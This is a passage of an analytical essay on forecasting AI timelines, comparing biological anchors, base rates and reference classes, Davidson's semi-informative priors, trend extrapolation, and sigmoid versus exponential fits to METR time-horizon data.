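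When the imagined Open Philanthropy defends its figure for algorithmic progress, Yudkowsky replies that he had been wondering which adjustable parameter produced a median of exactly thirty years. He is alluding to Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. In 2026, Alexander blamed the same parameter that Yudkowsky had mocked in 2021. Yudkowsky had also said that the estimate would err on the late side, because knowledge accumulates and researchers look for more efficient methods. But he didn't think a better value would fix the model, and the post-mortem doesn't settle whether it would.

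Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people had used the same report to reach medians of 15 years or less. This range shows that the model doesn't always give thirty years, but also how much the date depends on the person using it. He also defended Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020, arguing that most people in 1988 thought human-level AI was nowhere in sight, so if it arrives in the 2030s, Moravec will have been closer than they were.

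Karnofsky's main reply, in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, is that the method gives a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that Cotra described one expensive way to build it, and that by the time developers can afford it, somebody will have used either that way or a cheaper one. New methods can then only bring the date forward, so Yudkowsky's point that engineers will find a different route is a reason to expect transformative AI sooner.

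Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in the dialogue and concedes that it is partly fair. He can't claim that the report's distribution is predictably too late without treating it as a fair upper limit, which would mean that it contains information. He therefore separates his view that the biological estimate provides almost no information about dates from his belief that its dates are too late.

They still disagree about whether the compute-intensive approach would work. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain, with the training methods of the time, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about what one might expect of GPT-4. Models have since gone well beyond GPT-4. Part of the gain came from reasoning methods that developers introduced in 2024. He could fairly count these as a change in method, though a modest one compared with the new paradigm he had in mind.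 The brain-sized network in Cotra's calculation would have about 300 trillion parameters, some 740 times as many as Llama 3.1 405B.

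## How do forecasts from past technologies and base rates work?

Past projects and technologies have one advantage over the brain as a guide to AI: a forecaster can look up how they turned out.

### The outside view

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a team, including psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. The members' written estimates of how long they needed to finish ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

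The expert had made two forecasts. One came from the details of the plan in front of him, which Kahneman and his colleagues called the inside view. The other came from the results of comparable cases, the outside view. In 1979 Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned the outside view into a procedure, which Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2021), in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, summarise in five steps:

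1. Choose a reference class of similar cases.
2. Find or estimate the distribution of their outcomes.
3. Make an ordinary forecast of the case at hand.
4. Judge how well such forecasts predict outcomes, for instance by their correlation, r.
5. Move the forecast towards the average of the class.

In the simplest version, the last step is

adjusted forecast = class average + r × (own forecast − class average)

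Suppose the curriculum teams that finished took 8.5 years on average, and that the correlation between teams' own estimates and the actual times was 0.2 (an invented value). A forecast of two years would then become 8.5 + 0.2 × (2 − 8.5), or 7.2 years. If the correlation were zero, the forecaster should ignore her own estimate and use the average.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, used the method to set cost forecasts for the UK Department for Transport. For roads, he took 172 completed projects and worked out how far each had gone over budget. In 80% of them, the overrun was at most 32%. Planners who accept a 20% risk of overspending should add 32% to their estimate, so a £100 million road gets a budget of £132 million. The addition for rail is 57%. Consultants applied that figure to a planned Edinburgh tram line, which raised the estimate from a basic cost of £255 million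 to £400 million. The promoter had allowed for about £320 million.

This works because Britain and other countries have built many roads and railways. Flyvbjerg thinks the method helps most with projects that are new to their planners but use well-known technology. He accepts that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss outcomes with no precedent. Both problems apply to forecasts of advanced AI. Even so, people with the best records in forecasting tournaments often begin with a base rate, and a rough one can reveal when a forecaster is far too confident.

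### An experiment with analogies

Political and business forecasters often have only a few loosely similar cases. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether a fixed procedure would help forecasters use such cases better. They emailed experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguised where necessary, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes.

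Some experts simply chose an outcome. Others listed as many analogies as they could, rated each one's similarity to the conflict from 0 to 10, and marked which of the outcomes it resembled. The researchers, not the expert, then made the forecast by taking the outcome of the highest-rated analogy. These are the average results across the eight conflicts, with details from Green and Armstrong's 2004 working paper:

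| Source of the forecast | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | – | 28% |
| Unaided experts | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, and direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Part of the benefit came from taking the final decision away from the experts. In 22 cases, an expert's own forecast contradicted the analogies they had listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, but the mechanical rule would have been right 45% of the time.

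Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They also counted as "unaided" 44 forecasts from experts who had been asked for analogies but couldn't think of any. The analogy group therefore contained only people who knew of a relevant case, and the experts with several analogies may simply have known more about the subject. Years of experience in conflict management don't explain the results, however, since the more experienced experts did slightly worse.

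The outcomes in the experiment didn't specify timing, so an expert had to predict whether the takeover would succeed, but not when. Most forecasts about advanced AI are about timing, so a 46% success rate at picking one of a few outcomes is weak evidence of how well analogies can predict a date.

### Sixty-four years without success

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no base rate of its own because nobody has built it yet. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what a reasonable person should conclude from that alone. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since AI research began in 1956 who heard each year only how much had gone into the research and that AGI had not arrived.

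A natural starting point is a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next attempt after n failures and no successes. If each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failed attempt to build AGI, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

The rule has an absurd starting point, though. With no failures yet, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. Hardly any ambitious research project deserves such odds. Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the probability of success in the first trial, p. After n failures, the chance in the next trial becomes

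1 / (1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. To get the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, multiply the chances of failure and subtract from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

m / (1/p − 1 + n + m)

The formula assumes a particular rate at which failures should change the forecaster's estimate. Davidson calls this setting one "virtual success", and halving it changes the forecast only slightly at the values of p he prefers.

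Davidson sets p by analogy with past technologies. He considers the most informative reference class to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years. But the list contains only successes, so it makes such projects look easier than they are. Allowing for this, he conservatively estimates that a new project of this kind has a 25% chance of succeeding within 100 years. That corresponds to p = 1/300, since 100 / (299 + 100) is 25%.

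After 64 failures, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364, not much below the original 1/300. Someone who expected a wait of centuries learns little from 64 years without success. For the 16 years from 2021 to 2036:

16 / (299 + 64 + 16) = 4.2%

His other classes give different values of p. The last column follows from the formula.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
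|---|---|---|
| Technologies a field is trying to build, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.5% |
| The same class, conservative estimate | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class, optimistic estimate | 1/50 | 12% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% |

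Davidson considers the mathematical conjectures the least informative class, although they have the best data. The class he considers most informative supports forecasts from 0.5% to 12%, depending on how one interprets it, which is a wider range than all the other classes produce.

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains the framework, called the framework useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. Davidson agrees that research isn't literally a series of lottery draws, but argues that his results depend on the inputs rather than on that analogy. To check this, he modelled AGI as requiring several separate breakthroughs. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held at 25%, requiring 100 breakthroughs raised the forecast for 2036 from 4.2% to 6.9%, because early success becomes much less likely and the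 same total probability shifts to later years.

By design, the framework excludes evidence about how close AGI seems to be. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the same calculation gives 10 / (299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6%, for the remaining ten years to 2036. The forecast will have fallen by more than a third while nearly every measure of AI capability rose sharply. Davidson intended the result as a starting probability to be updated with other evidence, and quoting it as a complete forecast leaves out most of what is known about AI.

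### Counting trials in compute

Forecasters can bring in more evidence by changing what counts as a trial. A year in which compute grows fivefold might do more to bring AGI closer than a year in which compute hardly grows, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% rise in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system.

Davidson had to convert his first-trial probability from a yearly figure into one based on compute. A first-trial probability of 1/300 a year gives an even chance of success within 299 years. He took the 4.3% annual growth of American research as normal. At that rate, the cumulative amount of research doubles about 18 times in 299 years. He assumed, partly from data on image recognition, that one doubling of research is equivalent to about five doublings of compute, so the total is about 91 doublings of compute, or 27.3 orders of magnitude.

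For the past, he started from the compute that one dollar could buy in 1956. By 2020 compute had become 11 orders of magnitude cheaper, and GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million, for a total increase of 17.7 orders of magnitude. For the future, he assumed that prices would fall by another two orders of magnitude by 2036 and that the largest run would cost either $100 million or $100 billion. The same formula works directly in orders of magnitude:

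| What counts as progress | Even chance after | By 2020 | Added by 2036 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 299 | 64 | 16 | 4.2% |
| Compute, $100 million run | 27.3 | 17.7 | 3.3 | 7% |
| Compute, $100 billion run | 27.3 | 17.7 | 6.3 | 12% |

Davidson's own figures for the last two rows are 7.0% and 13%. The forecast rises even with cautious spending because compute had grown much faster than research normally does. By 2020, AI had covered 21% of the distance to an even chance of success when measured in years, but 65% when measured in compute.

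His published central estimate for compute is higher still, at 15%, but that figure also includes targets based on biology and a later starting date. He arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, by combining estimates based on calendar years, research effort and compute, and allowing for the possibility that AGI is impossible.

In this version, the difficulty of AGI is estimated by analogy and the number of future trials by extrapolation. The extrapolation has already proved wrong. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025, five times the cautious case's maximum through 2036. It also used 3.2 orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3, almost the full increase projected over 16 years in that case.

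We can update the calculation to start from Grok 4, assuming AGI hadn't arrived by then. If the largest run reaches 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, compute will have grown by another 2.6 orders of magnitude, and the chance of AGI over that period is 2.6 / (27.3 + 20.9 + 2.6), or about 5%. Counting calendar years instead of orders of magnitude gives just over 1%. Both estimates use the same judgement about how hard AGI is, so the fourfold difference comes entirely from the choice of unit.

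### Electricity and slow adoption

Economic historians usually study one case in depth instead of counting many. In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, Paul David used the history of electric power to try to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and the large productivity gains came in the 1920s.

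David argued that the gains required new factories. Owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. Later they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But few wanted to scrap a working factory to do so.

In his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on work with fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan expects AI to follow a similar course, with transformative effects that unfold over decades. He and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Each stage moves at its own pace, and better methods don't automatically speed up the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be especially slow in fields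 where mistakes are dangerous.

The analogy with electricity applies only to adoption. Electric motors already worked in the 1880s, so we can't use the history of how factories adopted them to predict when an AI system will be able to do a given job. Someone could accept everything David wrote and still expect AGI in 2028. The telecom boom of the 1990s, another popular comparison, concerns investment and is no more useful for predicting capability.

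Even for adoption, the expected delay is uncertain. In the survey of AI researchers mentioned earlier, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform people at every task. Sarma and colleagues also report a survey from a year before, in which the gap was 104 years. Researchers can't have learned that much about how businesses adopt technology in a single year, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

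The reorganisation that slowed electrification might also take less time with AI. Companies can get AI over the internet without new buildings, which should speed up adoption, but they still have to change jobs, procedures and responsibilities, which takes time. If AI becomes able to plan and carry out much of that reorganisation itself, electricity offers no guide to how long it will take, because people had to redesign factories for electric motors.

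### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson drew the opposite lesson from a longer history. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three roughly exponential modes of growth: hunting, farming and industry. The economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry.

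Growth became about 280 times faster at the first change and 60 times faster at the second. If a third change were similar, a doubling time of 15 years would shrink to between three weeks and three months. Each mode also lasted until output had grown by a factor of a few hundred. Hanson took this as a weak hint that another mode might begin within a century.

His forecast combines both methods. He fits a trend within a mode and uses the earlier transitions as analogies to forecast the next mode. There are only two earlier transitions, and output estimates for prehistory are very rough.

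The growth modes don't directly forecast capability either. They describe economic output, and the curves don't show that AI will cause the next transition. Hanson considers machine intelligence the most plausible cause, but for other reasons. The analogy does imply very fast adoption, since an economy can't double in weeks if its businesses take 40 years to reorganise.

The analogies to electricity and to past growth modes are consistent with the same history, since electrification happened within the industrial mode and helped to sustain it. The forecast depends on which one AI resembles more. If AI is like electricity, we should expect decades of gradual change, but if it is like farming and industry, growth could become dozens of times faster.

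### Which class is the right one?

Any event belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. For example, a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and runners. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty in 1949, according to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026). *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) reports the philosopher Alan Hájek's conclusion that every interpretation of probability faces some version of the problem.

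*A Unifying Perspective* argues that choosing a reference class isn't really a problem, and links the choice to the idea that scientific categories depend on our goals. This is convincing in insurance, where a company sells thousands of policies and can see which classes predict claims. But AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody will have a long record of results showing which class was best.

The dispute over whether AI is a "normal technology" shows how much can depend on the choice of reference class. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies or that we should expect it to be as controllable as they were. Technologies that spread at the same speed can be quite different in other ways, so a reference class that works for forecasting the pace of adoption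 may be the wrong one for forecasting risk or capability.

Forecasters can respond by weighting several classes. Davidson does this and also updates the weights, so that a class loses weight if it made 64 years without AGI unlikely. To test how much this helps, we can start with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/50, 1/300 and 1/3,000. These imply chances of 43%, 82% and 98% that AGI would not arrive by 2020. Updating changes their weights to 19%, 37% and 44%, and lowers the combined probability of AGI by 2036 from 5.7% to 4.2%.Past evidence does little to distinguish between the classes, so the forecast still depends mostly on the initial weights.

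Green and Armstrong's results also suggest some caution about averaging analogies. Experts who knew several analogies did better than those who knew one, but pooling all 210 analogies was only 39–40% accurate, compared with 46% for using each expert's closest match. It may be more useful to search widely for analogies than to count every one in the forecast.

Another remedy is to choose the reference class before anyone knows what forecast it will produce. The British transport figures were useful because the government had already assigned trams to rail, so a tram promoter couldn't pick a flattering set of past projects. This prevents cherry-picking, but the chosen class may still be the wrong one.

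With enough data, researchers can check for that too. To forecast a company's sales growth, Theising and colleagues built a class of earlier companies that resembled it in one respect, such as size, industry or profitability. If a class is good, a tenth of companies should land in the lowest tenth of its predictions, another tenth in the next, and so on. They tested this on 21,808 American firms from 1950 to 2019. Grouping firms by past operating margin worked particularly well, though the common practice was to group them by industry.

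Nobody can run that test for AGI. The closest substitute would be to list other ambitious technologies now and score the list later, but we would have to wait a long time to learn much from it. If ten technologies each had a 1% chance of arriving every year, there would be a 37% chance that none arrived within a decade. A decade without success would be weak evidence that the true chance was lower.

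The remaining option is to use only analogies that share a mechanism with the case being forecast. Davidson's compute version partly does this, because it assumes that growing compute drives progress and counts trials by how much compute grows. David's account of electricity fits the criterion better, since it identifies a cause of delay that we can look for in companies using AI. Hanson's growth modes are a weaker fit, because it isn't clear what farming and industry had in common that we could look for in AI.

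Requiring cases to share a mechanism makes an analogy more relevant but usually leaves fewer cases. Theising and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for companies, where a large class contains poor matches and a class of close matches may be too small to trust. For AI, this requirement can leave only one or two technologies, too few to calculate a base rate, so the forecaster has to test the mechanism instead. If David's explanation applies to AI, companies that redesign their work around it should gain much more than those that add it to existing routines, and economists can measure that difference without waiting 40 years.

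## Which method copes better with exponential growth?

People who continue an exponential series by intuition usually guess far too low. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed participants a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. Ninety percent of participants guessed less than half the correct value.

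Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describe the pattern behind such guesses. People seem to notice that the series grows by multiplication, but they use too small a factor. If the true factor per step is e^b, they use roughly e^(βb), where β is usually below 0.2. Someone with a β of 0.2 extends the pollution index by 1.2x a year instead of 2.7x and predicts about 400.

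Showing people more data points from the same stretch of growth didn't improve their forecasts. Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students three, five or seven numbers from the same stretch, with 20 seconds for each problem. For the slowest series, where the correct answer was about 8,100, their fitted equations imply guesses of about 780 with three numbers, 440 with five and 320 with seven. Wagenaar and Timmers suspected that people look at the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is split into more steps.

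Participants in this experiment were asked what would happen if the process went on "uninhibited", so the fact that many things that grow exponentially level off doesn't justify their low guesses.

How the growth is described also matters. *Intuition and exponential growth* asked participants to predict the spread of a disease and described the same growth either as a daily rate or as a doubling time.

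| Description of the growth | Median guess | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 5,000 | 12,923 |
| Doubles every 8 days | 15,000 | 13,105 |
| 26% a day | 15,000 | 999,253 |
| Doubles every 3 days | 256,000 | 997,376 |

*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports an experiment with 122 people, whose guesses about an epidemic were worst when the chart had a linear scale and the epidemic was already well advanced. Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people do considerably better with falling series. AI forecasters already use doubling times and logarithmic charts, which should reduce the bias in judging exponential growth, and a line fitted to logarithms doesn't have it.

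### Fifty-three technologies

The trend line can still be inaccurate. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. Starting from past dates, they used the previous six years of costs to forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to check.

They treated progress as a random walk with drift. If y is the logarithm of the cost, then

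yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where μ is the average yearly change and nₜ is a random shock. An ordinary regression treats a point below the trend line as a temporary deviation, so it expects the next points to return to the line. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and the forecast starts from the latest value. Grok 4, for example, fell well short of steady 5x growth from GPT-3. A regression line expects later models to make up the shortfall, but a random walk doesn't. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

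It also shows how the error should grow:

mean squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used, and τ is the number of years ahead being forecast. The τ inside the last bracket comes from new shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true growth rate. The τ²/m comes from estimating that rate with limited data, and it becomes larger than the τ term once τ exceeds m. The middle fraction corrects for having to estimate K as well.

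The real squared errors were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted.

The price of solar panels, for example, had been falling by about 10% a year, with K at 0.15 over 33 years of data. Extending this trend from 2013 to 2030 gives a median price of 18% of its 2013 level. Under the simple formula, one standard deviation is a factor of 2.1, and the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 1%. Correcting for runs of good and bad years raises the standard deviation to a factor of 2.8 and the chance to 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond published.

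The same reasoning applies to training compute. Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year for top language models covers only uncertainty about the growth rate. After four years, compute at the upper rate would be about five times compute at the lower rate. With six years of data, new shocks should add one and a half times as much variance as the error in the growth rate, according to the formula. Including them widens the range from a factor of 5 to about 13. This is a rough calculation, but it suggests that the range of a 2030 forecast is far too narrow if it includes only uncertainty about the growth rate.

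The method combines extrapolation with analogy. The central forecast for solar comes from solar's own history, but the confidence in its error bars comes from the other technologies, assuming they all follow the same kind of random process as solar. The analogy seems to work well here, partly because Farmer and Lafond could check it thousands of times.

Farmer and Lafond made their test easier by dropping 13 of their original 66 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the full period. One was nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. Technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and the fastest in the sample, DNA sequencing, got cheaper by a factor of about 2.3 a year. Training compute has grown more than twice as fast, so it lies well outside the range they tested.

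*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two ways of forecasting a technology's cost. One extrapolates from time, and the other from cumulative production, on the assumption that costs fall as makers gain experience. In most cases the two were wrong in the same direction and by similar amounts. Extrapolating AI capability from release dates and from compute should likewise give similar forecasts while compute grows steadily, and different ones only when its growth changes.

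### The solar forecasts

Official forecasters did much worse at predicting how quickly the world would install solar panels. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra of successive projections from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Each edition started from the latest figure for annual installations and projected that it would stay roughly constant. Installations kept growing, so the next edition started from a higher figure and again projected little change. If installations grow by, for example, 25% a year, they will be about three times the flat projection after five years.

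pv magazine reports on a study of the agency's outlooks from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate while those for renewables, and solar in particular, had been far too low. The agency was therefore capable of forecasting a quantity that grows slowly. Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years* shows the corrections still coming in 2022, when the agency's forecast for renewable growth was 28% above the one from 2021 and 76% above the one from 2020.

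The IEA's main scenario projects what government policies would lead to, so it isn't quite a forecast, but commercial forecasts of solar growth were also too low. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected in 2019 that annual installations would peak at 120–125 gigawatts through 2024. The industry installed about 135 gigawatts in 2020, during a pandemic. BloombergNEF's 2019 range for 2021 was 124–157 gigawatts, which it later raised to 160–209. Way, Ives and colleagues report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of the energy economy also underestimated the growth of renewables and overestimated their cost.

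These forecasters had data, models and years of feedback, and they still expected growth to stop almost immediately. But extending the curve could go badly wrong too. Farmer and Lafond noted that a simple extrapolation of solar's growth would have it supplying 20% of the world's energy by 2027. With a year to go, solar is far below that. Their method gives a wide range for the price of panels over one or two decades, and they had no tested method for forecasting the quantity installed.

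### When does a curve start to bend?

A forecaster who always extrapolates the current trend will eventually miss a change in it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for the next generation.

The usual way to model such a history is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

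h = H / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

H is the ceiling and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is halfway to the ceiling and stops getting steeper. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exponential. When the exponential has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the sigmoid is only 9% below it. METR's 95% interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is too wide to detect a 9% gap. Even when the exponential has reached half the ceiling, the sigmoid is only a third below it. Forecasters can therefore learn very little from the measurements about where the ceiling is until growth has nearly reached it.

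Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's time horizons had already passed the inflection point. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and estimated the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid, but found an inflection point far in the future.

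The choice of scale probably explains much of the difference. METR fits its trend to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves. On that scale, missing a three-hour horizon by 10% is an error of 18 minutes, which adds 324 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-4's four-minute horizon by a factor of two adds only 16. The last few models therefore determine the shape of the curve, and the five years of steady growth before them have little effect.

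Ge and colleagues compared several curves by their mean squared error on the same 15 models:

| Curve | How they were fitted | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | To raw horizons | 27 |
| METR's exponential | To logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Multiplied sigmoids | To success or failure on each task | 204 |
| Multiplied splines (flexible curves) | To success or failure on each task | 512 |
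| Multiplied exponentials | To success or failure on each task | 2,875 |

The errors must be in squared minutes, since the horizons were at most a few hours. A typical miss was therefore about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 for METR's exponential.

The sigmoid has by far the lower error, but Ge and colleagues say its comparison with METR's exponential isn't fair. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising the error shown in the table, whereas METR fitted its exponential by minimising a different one. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two. Every curve is scored on the data used to fit it, so the scores are weak evidence of how well it predicts the next model. The last three rows are more comparable with one another, and in those the sigmoids still beat the exponentials.

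Those rows come from a second model, which treats capability as a product:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is what a language model can do without training to reason step by step, and "reasoning" is what that training adds. Each follows its own sigmoid, with fitted inflection points in November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, base models were levelling off just as reasoning became the main source of gains, and the combination looked like one smooth exponential.

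Ge and colleagues also prove a general result for several technologies that multiply together, each following a sigmoid, with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially while all the technologies are in their early phase. Its growth rate drops each time one levels off, and the product is nearly flat after the last inflection. With three technologies, the growth rate falls in rough steps from three units to two, then one, then zero. In this model, growth keeps up its pace only if new technologies arrive about as fast as old ones level off.

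Extending METR's trend line then assumes that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Ge and colleagues don't say how likely that is and leave the question to people who know the field. A base rate of past breakthroughs could provide an estimate, but it would raise the same problems of choosing a reference class.

### What later models scored

The single sigmoid's forecast proved wrong almost immediately. Kwa and colleagues measured a horizon of nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. If the curve was at about that height when it reached its inflection point in June, its ceiling was twice that, or about four hours. By January 2026, METR had measured a horizon of about five hours for a model that wasn't in the sample. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, the same month as the preprint, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and an interval that lay entirely above the ceiling.

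METR had changed its task suite in the meantime, and the new suite tends to widen differences between models. That explains some of the gap but is unlikely to explain a factor of three. As Nguyen and Fithian note, METR's original plot ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos, for which METR reported at least 16 hours.

The multiplied sigmoids lasted longer, since their projection stayed close to METR's until July 2026. Doubling every seven months from five hours in January gives about nine hours by July. A sigmoid can at most double after its inflection point, so with base ability already levelling off, this model could reach perhaps 18 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of about a working week is more than twice that rough ceiling, though horizons that long are uncertain. Ge and colleagues could reply that another breakthrough had arrived, but because the model allows for new breakthroughs,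 it is hard to refute.

Astral Codex Ten ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first among premature claims that a trend is a sigmoid, ahead of solar forecasts and the United Nations' repeated predictions that falling birth rates are about to level off. This is a little harsh, because Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said they aimed to show how fragile the forecasts were, not to make a rigorous one of their own. Their conference version is bolder, and its title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, no longer has a question mark.

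Some of the argument is about units. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that Epoch's capability index rises in a nearly straight line while the time horizon curves upwards, though both show essentially the same progress. If five index points correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as Naam's rule of thumb has it, linear growth in the index is exponential growth in the horizon. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the scale. A plateau should appear on both scales. If the horizon were stuck at four hours, the index should be flat too, but it has kept rising.

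### Did compute growth end as predicted?

Two earlier forecasts also predicted that a trend would soon end, this time in training compute. In 2018 Ryan Carey, in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, responded to OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. He compared the rising cost with what anyone could pay and concluded that the trend could last at most another 3.5 to 10 years. In 2022 Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University argued in *AI and Compute* that the trend was unsustainable. They expected costs, chip supplies and engineering difficulties to prevent developers from relying only on more compute over the next decade.

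Both were right about the 3.4-month doubling, which had already stalled when Carey wrote. The compute used in the largest training run grew about 1,600-fold between GPT-3 in 2020 and xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025. It would have grown about 300,000-fold if the 3.4-month doubling had resumed with GPT-3.

Compute still grew 1,600-fold in five years, so anyone who took these forecasts to mean that it would soon stop growing would have been as wrong as the solar forecasters. Carey's reasoning shows why. Dividing a maximum budget by a growth rate gives the date by which that rate has to fall, but not the rate that will follow. Growth in training compute slowed from 11.5x a year, on OpenAI's figures, to about 4x or 5x. Developers kept paying for training even as its cost rose roughly a hundredfold between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

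Lohn and Musser's broader claim has partly held up. Developers found large gains elsewhere, notably in reasoning methods, but also kept building larger data centres.

Growth slowed to a lower exponential rate, which fits neither of the two options the debate often presents, a single exponential and a sigmoid. A cost limit is a better reason to expect a slowdown than the shape of a curve fitted to 15 points, but growth after the slowdown still has to be forecast separately.

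### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Astral Codex Ten argues that forecasters who don't know what is driving a trend or what would stop it should default to Lindy's law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The post compares this to walking past a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If that was ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely. If it was 100,000 years ago, arriving just before the next one would be a remarkable coincidence.

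The argument can be made exact. Suppose a trend has lasted T years, and that we have come across it at a random point in its life. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The trend will end within another t years only if that share is more than T / (T + t). So

chance of ending within t years = t / (T + t)

If we date the current era of AI scaling from 2019, T is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The median remaining lifetime is seven years, but the mean is infinite because very long-lived trends remain fairly likely.

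This applies a base rate to a trend, and the calculation is nearly the same as Laplace's rule. If we count each year that the trend survives as a failed attempt to end it, Laplace's rule gives a 2/(7 + 2 + 1) chance, or 20%, that it ends within two years. The rule's high odds for the first few years, which led Davidson to reject it for AGI, are less absurd here because many trends do end early.

The answer depends heavily on which trend we mean and when it began.

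| Trend | Age in autumn 2026 | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute since 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 24% |
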